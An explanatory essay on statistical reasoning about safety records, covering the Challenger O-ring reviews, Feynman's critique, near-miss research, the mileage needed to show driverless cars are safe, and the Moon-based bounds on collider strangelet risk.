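Each of the Shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. Crews at the launch site connected the cases at three "field joints", and another joint held the nozzle. Two rubber O-rings, a quarter of an inch thick and about 37 feet around, sealed each field joint, and putty shielded them from the hot gas. Richard Feynman (1987), a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, explained in a lecture that an O-ring normally sits in a gap that stays the same size. In the booster, pressure bowed the walls outward and opened the joint, so the rubber had to expand within a fraction of a second to keep it sealed.

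According to the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, filled a booster case with pressurised water in 1977, before the Shuttle first flew, and found that the joint opened when it should have closed. The second O-ring, meant as a backup, could also come off its seat. In December 1982 NASA formally stopped counting on the backup, though managers still assumed that it would nearly always work.

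Before each launch, engineers and managers held flight readiness reviews to decide whether it was safe to fly. The table shows some of the damage they considered or should have considered.

| Flight | Damage | Grounds for flying again |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | A field joint's first ring lost 0.053 inches | The next review did not discuss it |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | At most 0.090 inches could erode, and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 missing |
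| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas passed the first ring in two field joints and heated a second ring | Limited exposure to the gas, and a second ring |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A nozzle joint's first ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the second lost 0.032 | A leak test at higher pressure would catch a bad ring |

The margin in the second row is about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, later told the commission that it was "a factor of two and a half". He compared the 0.125 inches missing from a ring that had sealed in a later test with the worst erosion seen in a field joint, instead of the worst that the engineers had calculated.

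Safe landings made reviewers more willing to accept damage. They dismissed new erosion as "within the data base" of earlier flights, and NASA's tracking system carried forward only problems outside it. In a hearing exhibit, NASA counted erosion in 6 of 171 field joints and 16 of 57 nozzle joints. It pointed out, as reassurance, that every field joint examined had sealed.

On Flight 51-B, the first ring eroded by nearly twice the calculated maximum, which should have ended this line of argument. Mulloy explained that the maximum applied only if the first ring sealed, and this one never had. He described the calculation fairly, but this means it assumed that the ring would seal, which the reviews were supposed to establish. He then imposed a launch constraint, which required each review to address the problem before the next flight, but waived it for six flights in a row, the last of them immediately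 before Challenger's final flight.

The proposed remedy, a leak test, blew air into the joint and made holes in the putty, which later focused hot gas on the rubber. As testers raised the pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage to those joints rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

### Feynman's appendix

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman asked where the managers got their confidence. At a loss rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature rockets, and that special care might achieve better than 1 in 100, but probably not 1 in 1,000.

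NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that with a crew on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA had once tried to calculate such risks. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the estimates for the Apollo Moon programme were so appalling that managers stopped the analysis to avoid alarming the public.

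Feynman compared the flight reviews to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. With one bullet in six chambers, a player survives the first shot 83% of the time, so survival is only 1.2 times as likely with an empty gun as with a loaded one. The Shuttle's record was worse than one survived shot, because it also included the eroded rings. Feynman argued that if the chance of losing a Shuttle had really been 1 in 100,000, NASA would have seen only perfect flights. It had also seen troubles and near failures, as would be expected if the chance were much higher.

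Feynman objected most to the claim of a "safety factor of three". After flight 51-C, officials noted that the erosion was only a third as deep as a cut that had made a ring fail in an experiment. A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the largest load it is expected to meet. If a bridge is designed to carry three times its expected load, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor. The O-rings were not designed to erode, and since nobody understood why the erosion varied, nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

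Thiokol had a mathematical model of erosion, but Feynman dismissed it as curve fitting. In the model, erosion was proportional to the heat raised to the power 0.58, a number chosen to fit data on a similar material. Some of those data points lay at twice the fitted value, so that scatter alone made erosion of twice the predicted amount unsurprising.

Feynman found the same lowering of standards for the Shuttle's main engines, although they worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Turbine blades in a fuel pump kept cracking. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aircraft, counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA proposed to count only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Because this clean record came from changing the definition, it was not evidence for NASA's argument that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to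 catch them in time, though the argument may be correct.

Feynman put the risk at roughly 1%. The Shuttles flew 135 missions, and the crews died on two of them, or about 1 in 68.

### The flights missing from the chart

The forecast for Challenger's launch was 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any previous launch. The night before, people at NASA and Thiokol held a three-hour telephone call about what the cold might do to the O-rings. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley described the data behind that discussion in a 1989 article, and Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the article's introduction for students. The participants had a chart of the seven flights with damage to the field joints. The coldest of these flights, at 53°F, had the most damage, but the warmest, at 75°F, had the second most, and the participants concluded that the history showed no effect of temperature.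 Cherry wonders whether they would have read the chart correctly if the warmest flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

The chart left out the 16 flights without damage because people thought they gave no information about temperature. All 16 had launched at 66°F or above. In Simonoff's (1999) list of 23 flights, all four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 250. Survivorship bias usually comes from missing failures, but this chart was missing the successes, so nobody could see that they had all happened in warmer weather.

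Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a curve relating temperature to damage and estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced that chance to about 2%.

These estimates are uncertain because they extend the curve far beyond the data, as a similar calculation in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* shows. At 31°F, the estimated chance that the first ring in a given joint erodes is 95%, but the 90% interval runs from 50% to nearly 100%. Gas blew past about 29% of the eroded rings, and when it did, it damaged the second ring about 29% of the time. Nobody knew how often a damaged second ring would fail, because none had. If the chance was 1 in 4, the risk of a joint failure on the flight was between 1% and 12%, and even 1% is a thousand times the managers' estimate.

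Evidence from before the launch supported the statisticians' choice of temperature, so the choice did not rest only on hindsight. In a 1985 bench test at Thiokol, engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart as the joint would. At 100°F the rubber kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued that temperature mattered, but the company called the temperature data inconclusive in its final recommendation and supported the launch.

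### Why the reasoning seemed sound

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described what happened as "the normalization of deviance" and rejected the explanation that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her account as one in which people gradually redefined anomalies as normal, within a culture of production pressure, allegiance to hierarchy and rule-following. On this view, the engineers were doing their jobs. They investigated the erosion, found a plausible cause, ran tests and documented a margin, and each decision went only a little further than the last. The evidence was also mixed, because some warm flights had shown damage while the two flights before the cold launch of January 1985 had shown none.

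Vaughan's account explains well why nobody stopped, since there was no obvious point at which to do so, but it explains less well why some engineers never accepted the reasoning. In 1977 Leon Ray at Marshall called leaving the joint unchanged "unacceptable". In July 1985 Boisjoly warned that if the first ring in a field joint failed to seal, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. His colleague Robert Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the problem, but admitted he had not told the right people. The commission put more weight on such failures of communication, and found that NASA's most senior reviewers had not heard about the launch constraint or the worry about cold.

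The reviewers originally expected no erosion. Then they accepted up to 0.090 inches, and finally they accepted a first ring that had failed completely, because the second had held. If nothing short of a lost Shuttle would have made them stop the flights, the reviews were not severe tests in Mayo's sense, and passing one was not evidence of safety, however carefully the engineers had done each analysis.

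### Foam

On 1 February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. NASA's requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the Shuttle, but foam had hit Shuttles since the early flights. They kept landing safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster, and the flights continued.

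Sally Ride, who served on both the Rogers Commission and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, noticed "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia accident. In both cases, NASA had kept flying with a known problem, and managers had then dismissed engineers' concerns and decided that it did not threaten a particular flight. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that makes this comparison, so it is not independent confirmation of her theory. The comparison does show that NASA had not applied the lesson of Challenger to another part of the shuttle.

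### Experiments on near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious failure but did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss in which luck had prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

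In further experiments, participants who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than those who did not. They had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, but the same probability felt less dangerous to them. Someone who is unsure of a failure rate should lower their estimate a little after a success, but feeling safer when the estimate has not changed is a mistake.

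In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied similar choices about hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. The wording of an incident report may therefore affect whether anyone acts on it.

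It is less clear how far these results apply outside experiments. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of evacuations in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran threatened the coast soon afterwards. The study found no sign that the first storm had made people ignore warnings about the second. People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses, as *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* found with a questionnaire developed on 298 respondents.

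Even people who count correctly can be misled by their own experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students choices such as a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. Half read the odds, and half learned them by sampling outcomes on a computer. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled. The samplers typically drew about 15 outcomes in total. Someone who drew seven of those from the risky option had a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss.

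Small samples therefore explain much of the difference, because people who never saw the loss had no reason to fear it. But some underweighting of rare events remained when Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) gave participants samples that matched the true odds exactly. The Shuttle's managers also had a small sample, but the damaged rings gave them evidence of the risk.

### Margin or flaw

The chance of losing a Shuttle to the O-rings is the chance of damage multiplied by the chance that damage leads to disaster. Before Challenger, seven flights had damage in the field joints and survived. At 95% confidence, that record is consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 35% per damaged flight. Heat or gas had damaged a backup ring on only two flights. The ring held both times, which rules out only a failure chance above 78%. Surviving the damage was therefore weak evidence of a safety margin.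 The design was supposed to prevent such damage, so the fact that it occurred was strong evidence against the design.

A near miss is evidence of a safety margin when the designers expected that kind of damage, know what limits the damage, and have measured how much of it the part can take in the conditions it will face. A climbing rope that holds a fall can meet this standard, because its makers expect falls, drop weights on sample ropes until they break, and know roughly how hard a climber can fall. But if the rope comes back cut halfway through and nobody knows why, the near miss is evidence of a flaw, and the climber should not use the rope again just because it held.

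The Shuttle's software team followed this rule. Feynman reports that a separate group tested each new version as a customer would, looking for faults. The team treated any error found at that stage as very serious and investigated its origin, even though no flight had been at risk. There had been only about six such errors, and Feynman found no sign of slipping standards.

Near misses are useful only if people report them. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that Peter Madsen studied two decades of problems on NASA's unmanned flights and found that people were less likely to report near misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety. A drop in reports may therefore mean that the detection probability has fallen at a time when the system most needs monitoring.

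## Driverless cars: counting miles against human drivers

The Shuttle's managers had 24 flights to judge from, whereas Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the US, or 1.09 per 100 million miles, and driverless cars can be measured against that rate. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they met this standard.

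### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

Let F be the chance of a death in one mile, which is 1.09 × 10^-8 for human drivers. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car does no worse takes

3 / F ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

Passing this test would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. A car that is 20% safer has a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, compared with 5% for one that merely matches human drivers. The safer car would therefore usually fail, and because it is less than twice as likely to pass as the other, a pass would be weak evidence that a car is safer than human drivers.

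Showing that driverless cars have a death rate 20% lower than human drivers takes enough miles for the difference in deaths to be larger than chance would likely produce. Over 11 billion miles, there would be about 124 deaths at the human rate and about 99 at the lower rate, while chance alone typically moves such a count by about 10. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this distance would give an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence. Their fleet of 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive that far. Demonstrating an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles.

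They concluded that companies could not prove the cars safe by driving them before release, and suggested pilot services under rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since built up its record largely by running a driverless taxi service. Before each release, it uses other methods to decide whether the release is safe enough, and it later checks those decisions against the record.

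### Deaths in Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety data page. That is close to RAND's figure, but people have died in crashes involving the cars. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man (Humanoid Liability). That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another driver then ran him over and fled (Boing Boing, 2025). *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a later death, in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into a Waymo's path.

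These deaths belong in the count even though other drivers set off the crashes, because RAND's human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. Leaving them out for driverless cars alone would repeat what NASA did with the cracked turbine blades. With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate of 2013. The comparison is rough, because the national rate covers motorways and country roads and counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

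It drove about 50 million of its miles between April and June. At that pace, 11 billion would take more than 50 years. For other operators even this much arithmetic may be impossible, because US companies must report crashes but not miles, as the IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* points out. (The IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund.)

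### Counting injuries instead

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles. RAND calculated that 3.9 million miles without causing an injury would show, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do, and that 161 million miles would probably be enough to demonstrate a 20% improvement. Waymo's cars have now driven more than 161 million miles. They were in about 183 crashes that injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers are about 3 and 58. Even allowing for chance in so small a count, the reduction is at least 85%.

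The improvement varies by type of crash:

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

In nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, the other car came from behind, where a careful driver can do least to avoid it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that had caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. In July 2026 the IIHS published a comparison, which Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reproduces. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in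 four cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

Using injuries to judge the risk of death assumes that a system that reduces injuries also reduces deaths. There are good reasons to expect this. Alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the US, and a driverless car can't have a drunk driver. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

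However, the simulations use crashes that human drivers had, and driverless cars may kill people in new ways. Kalra and Paddock gave cyberattacks as an example. Suppose a fault appears once in 100 million miles and kills someone each time. It would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance, enough alone to bring the cars roughly to the national human death rate. But the number of injury crashes would rise only from 183 to 186, still 82% fewer than human drivers would have had. The improvement also differs between types of severe crash. Waymo had 9 head-on collisions that set off an airbag where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could easily be luck.

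The large fall in injuries probably comes with some fall in deaths, but the injury figures don't show how much.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers estimate how often human drivers would have crashed on Waymo's trips. They divide the number of police-reported crashes in the same counties by the miles people drove there, counting only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, other than freeways. They then give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The resulting benchmark depends heavily on location. For injury crashes, it is 6.7 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.5 in Los Angeles.

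The human crash rate depends on whether you count crashes or crashed vehicles, since a collision between two cars is one crash involving two vehicles. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its figures with the lower number would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

Minor crashes distort the comparison in the same direction. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that drivers do not report 60% of crashes with only property damage, or 32% of those with injuries. Waymo must report any contact that allegedly causes damage, and in 41% of its reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Totals that include such minor contacts therefore compare drivers whose crashes are recorded at very different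 rates. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human benchmark to account for unreported cases. Without that correction, its estimated reduction in these crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on the correction.

The rules for inclusion can also make Waymo's record look worse. In July 2026 a car in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the federal report, which lists this as a Waymo crash with serious injuries. But the company's comparison leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. Police data on human drivers have the same omission, but a driverless car that stops in odd places might cause more such crashes.

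The comparison does not correct for every difference. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the data on human mileage do not give the time of day. None of the cities gets much snow. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The record is therefore strong evidence of how the cars perform where they have been driven, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform in a blizzard.

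The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance data suggest that the cars' age matters little. In 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The average driver may be a reasonable benchmark for deciding whether to replace today's traffic, but an 82% reduction against that average does not tell a careful driver how a driverless taxi compares with her own driving.

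### Combining miles with earlier evidence

RAND's calculation uses none of what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used conservative Bayesian inference to add that knowledge without specifying a full prior. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident, from simulations and checks of the backup safety systems, that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The least favourable prior puts the other 10% on cars only just worse than human drivers, because those are the hardest to detect in testing.

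The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good enough, and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. The miles therefore have to supply a likelihood ratio of only 2.1. Each death-free mile multiplies the odds by about e^F, so the distance required is

ln 2.1 / F ≈ 69 million miles,

a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor with only 10% confidence at the start has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a ratio of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Evidence from before the road test is worth hundreds of millions of miles here, for anyone who can justify it.

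After a single death, the confident assessor would need about 1.6 billion miles in total to claim that the car matches human drivers, compared with about 435 million by RAND's method, which uses no prior. The least favourable prior now supposes that a good car would be practically perfect, with the lowest death rate the assessor thinks possible, so a death counts heavily against it. If deaths count regardless of fault, the assessor's original 90% confidence is also hard to defend, because other drivers will keep running into even a perfect car. Waymo's record shows serious crashes about 20 times rarer than human drivers', rather than 100 times.

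### Failures without a label

These calculations assume that the record of failures is complete and correct. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when a log records that a failure occurred but not which kind. Its example is a monitor inside the car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger.

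The missing label makes no difference until the monitor fails, but after one failure it can make a large one. If the log records the failure as a miss, a sceptic can suppose that an adequate monitor would almost never miss a danger and would fail only through false alarms, so the miss is strong evidence that this monitor is inadequate. The sceptic can't argue this way if the log records only that a failure occurred, and confidence recovers sooner. In one case, an assessor needs about 10 billion further correct decisions to regain confidence with the unlabelled log and about 10 trillion with the labelled one. Under slightly weaker assumptions, confidence never recovers with the labelled log.

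Such numbers come from extreme priors that few engineers would hold, so they are of little use in judging how dangerous any actual monitor is. They do show that a method can treat its data conservatively and still give an optimistic result because a detail is missing. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest.

They leave the problem of wrong labels for others to study, though labels are hard to get right. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, someone has to use a simulation to work out whether there would have been one. In Waymo's data, errors matter most where counts are small. The company uses police reports to decide whether a crash was serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get a report. If three of these unknown cases turned out to be serious, the count of serious crashes would double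 from three to six and the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%. Three more cases would barely change the count of 183 injury crashes.

### Old miles and new software

Waymo keeps updating its software, so its 271.3 million miles combine the records of different systems. In October 2026 the company was also opening its service to the public in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa and preparing a new version of its Ojai vehicle (Waymo, 2026). In an exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini defends RAND's conclusion but points out that RAND's calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way it is used changes. A claim that software is "proven in use" needs the same assumption.

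Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool data across versions, and even across manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic braking. Splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much harm the service has prevented so far. But someone riding tomorrow wants to know how safe the current release is, and the old miles are evidence of that only to the extent that the new version resembles the old or improves on it.

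Zhao and colleagues calculated how many death-free miles a new version needs after the old version has driven the 69 million that the confident assessor required. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no miles of its own. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from the start. At Waymo's recent pace, driving those distances would take about five weeks and ten months. A 20% doubt adds so many miles because the method uses the most pessimistic assumption for every case in which the update made the car less safe.

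The results so far suggest that Waymo's updates have not broadly reduced safety. Waymo's study of its first 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, almost the same as the figures for 271.3 million miles. Waymo's June 2026 analysis, which covered about 220 million miles, already showed an 82% reduction in injury crashes. If the cars had crashed as often as human drivers over the next 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have dropped to about 67%. A release that handled one uncommon situation badly would not have noticeably changed the overall figure.

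### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its lights flashing and its stop sign out, because children may cross the road. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin. The school district had confirmed 24 alleged violations that school year by 14 January 2026, according to The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school*. Waymo had issued a software recall in December 2025, but the violations continued.

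The company's spokesperson answered that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers, and that it was working towards performing better than them around school buses. The crash comparison may be accurate, but it doesn't address the complaint, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash. Even if one of those cars had hit and injured a child, Waymo's pedestrian-injury crashes would have risen only from seven to eight, and its reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 93% to 91%.

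Defenders of the totals can argue that crashes hurt people, not violations, and that human drivers pass school buses too. If the aim is to reduce injuries overall, a car with this fault may still be much the better choice, and withdrawing it would probably do harm. Regulators can keep the cars running while engineers fix the fault. One driver's bad habit affects one car, whereas a software fault affects the whole fleet, and a single repair can remove it. The low total justifies keeping the cars on the road during that repair, but it does not justify leaving the fault in place.

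Investigators therefore look at individual events as well as rates. In the crash in The Independent's headline, a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child reported minor injuries, so the Waymo statistics include it as one minor-injury crash. NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, opened an inquiry into the cause, and NHTSA opened its own evaluation on 28 January.

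The school-bus fault can appear only when a car meets a stopped bus, so the relevant exposure is the number of those encounters, and most of the 271.3 million miles include none. If the repaired software stopped correctly in 300 independent encounters, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1%. Engineers could stage that many in a few weeks, provided they varied the roads, the light and the position of the bus. These trials would test the repair more severely than another hundred million ordinary miles, although a 1% failure rate would still be too high with thousands of buses stopping every school day.

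## The Moon's survival and the safety of particle colliders

Engineers can stage hundreds of encounters with a school bus and repair the car if it fails, but they cannot run such trials on a machine whose first failure might destroy the Earth. Physicists faced that problem in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The machine would send gold nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring at almost the speed of light and smash them together. Some people feared that a collision could create a particle that would consume the planet. In response, physicists pointed to similar collisions in nature, above all on the Moon.

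### Strangelets

According to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the alarm began on the letters page of *Scientific American*. Readers had asked whether RHIC might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but that it might make "strangelets". He compared the worry about them to ice-nine, a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches. Wilczek thought a disaster implausible, but the press took an interest, and Brookhaven's director asked him and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to review the danger.

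Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would also contain many quarks of a heavier kind, called strange. Nobody has observed a strangelet. The committee, made up of Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, reported in 1999 and revised its report the next year. The revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, sets out four conditions for a catastrophe. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to meet other matter, collisions would have to be able to make such lumps, and the stable form would have to carry a negative charge.

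Nuclei are positively charged, so a positive strangelet would repel them and sit harmlessly in the collider wall. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then attract another nucleus. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes a possible end result, an object with roughly the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres.

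The committee considered all four conditions unlikely, especially that collisions could make a dangerous strangelet. Strangelets would be cold and fragile, while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. One model, based on how often earlier accelerators had produced light nuclei, predicted one typical dangerous strangelet in 10^46 collisions, while RHIC was planned to produce 2 × 10^11 collisions in total. But physicists cannot calculate the properties of strange matter exactly, so the committee also looked for evidence in nature.

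### Counting collisions on the Moon

Cosmic rays are particles, including some heavy nuclei, that travel through space at close to the speed of light. On Earth they mostly hit the light nuclei of the atmosphere. The Moon has no atmosphere, so they hit its soil, which contains iron. If collisions between heavy nuclei could make dangerous strangelets, a strangelet should have converted the Moon into strange matter long ago.

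1. Iron nuclei with an energy of at least 10 GeV (billion electronvolts) per proton or neutron hit the Moon about 5 × 10^12 times a second. This energy matches that of the AGS, an older Brookhaven accelerator.
2. About 1.2% of the nuclei in lunar soil are iron, so about 6 × 10^10 of those hits each second are iron on iron. Over 5 billion years, that makes about 10^28 collisions.
3. Strangelets made on the Moon would be more likely to break up before coming to rest than those made at RHIC. The committee allowed for this by dividing the count by a million, which leaves 10^22.
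4. Let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a strangelet that survives to do harm. The expected number of such strangelets on the Moon is then 10^22 × p. The Moon is still there, so the committee took this number to be less than one, which puts p below 10^-22.

The risk over RHIC's planned ten years is therefore below

2 × 10^11 × 10^-22 = 2 × 10^-11,

or 1 in 50 billion.

This assumes that iron nuclei at AGS energy are a fair model for gold nuclei at RHIC energy. To match RHIC, a cosmic ray hitting a stationary nucleus needs about 2,000 times the energy in step 1, and such rays are about 500,000 times rarer. Cosmic rays as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron ones. The bound on the risk of catastrophe depends on which collisions count:

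| Collisions accepted as a fair model | At AGS energy | At RHIC energy |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron | 2 × 10^-11 | 10^-5 |
| Gold on iron | 2 × 10^-6 | No bound |
| Gold on gold | No bound | No bound |

Jaffe and his colleagues trusted the lowest figure most, because nearly all models predict that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and because they considered iron a reasonable heavy nucleus. Both reasons come from physics. Someone who rejects them and insists on evidence from gold hitting gold can learn nothing from the Moon, for the same reason that ordinary driving provides little evidence of how a driverless car behaves around a school bus.

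### Too fast to survive

Dar and colleagues found a flaw in arguments of this kind. At RHIC, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so their motions cancel and some of the debris may be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris continues forward at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet should be about as fragile as a nucleus, which has a fair chance of surviving a collision only below about a tenth of that speed. In the worst case, strangelets form only at the centre of the collision and move with the debris as a whole. All those made on the Moon would then break up in the soil, while those made at RHIC could come to rest in the building, so the Moon would survive no matter how dangerous RHIC was.

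The committee called this distribution of speeds "bizarre", because known particles do not emerge from collisions that way. It instead assumed a spread of speeds, so that a few lunar strangelets would be slow enough to survive. The factor of a million in step 3 is slightly harsher than the worst of the four spreads it tried.

Dar and colleagues instead considered head-on collisions in nature. Two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally collide head-on in interstellar space, and a strangelet made this way could be slow enough to come to rest in the thin gas there. When that gas collapsed to form a star, the strangelet would be inside and would consume the star, probably in an explosion like a supernova.

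They calculated that the gas that forms one star would collect about 10^16 × p strangelets in ten billion years. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, so strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10^16 × p stars a year in each galaxy. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and would have noticed if a new cause had added half as many again. This puts p below 10^-19 and the risk over RHIC's ten years below 2 × 10^-8, or 1 in 50 million. The calculation counts only nuclei about as heavy as gold, at RHIC's energy or above, so it does not need to substitute iron for gold.

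The argument from stars requires strangelets to be long-lived. A strangelet that decayed after a second would have had ample time to start absorbing matter at RHIC, but one made in space would have vanished millions of years before the gas around it formed a star. The lunar argument avoids this problem because a strangelet made on the Moon is already surrounded by matter. Each argument therefore covers a case that the other misses, and both fail only if strangelets have at least two unfavorable properties at once.

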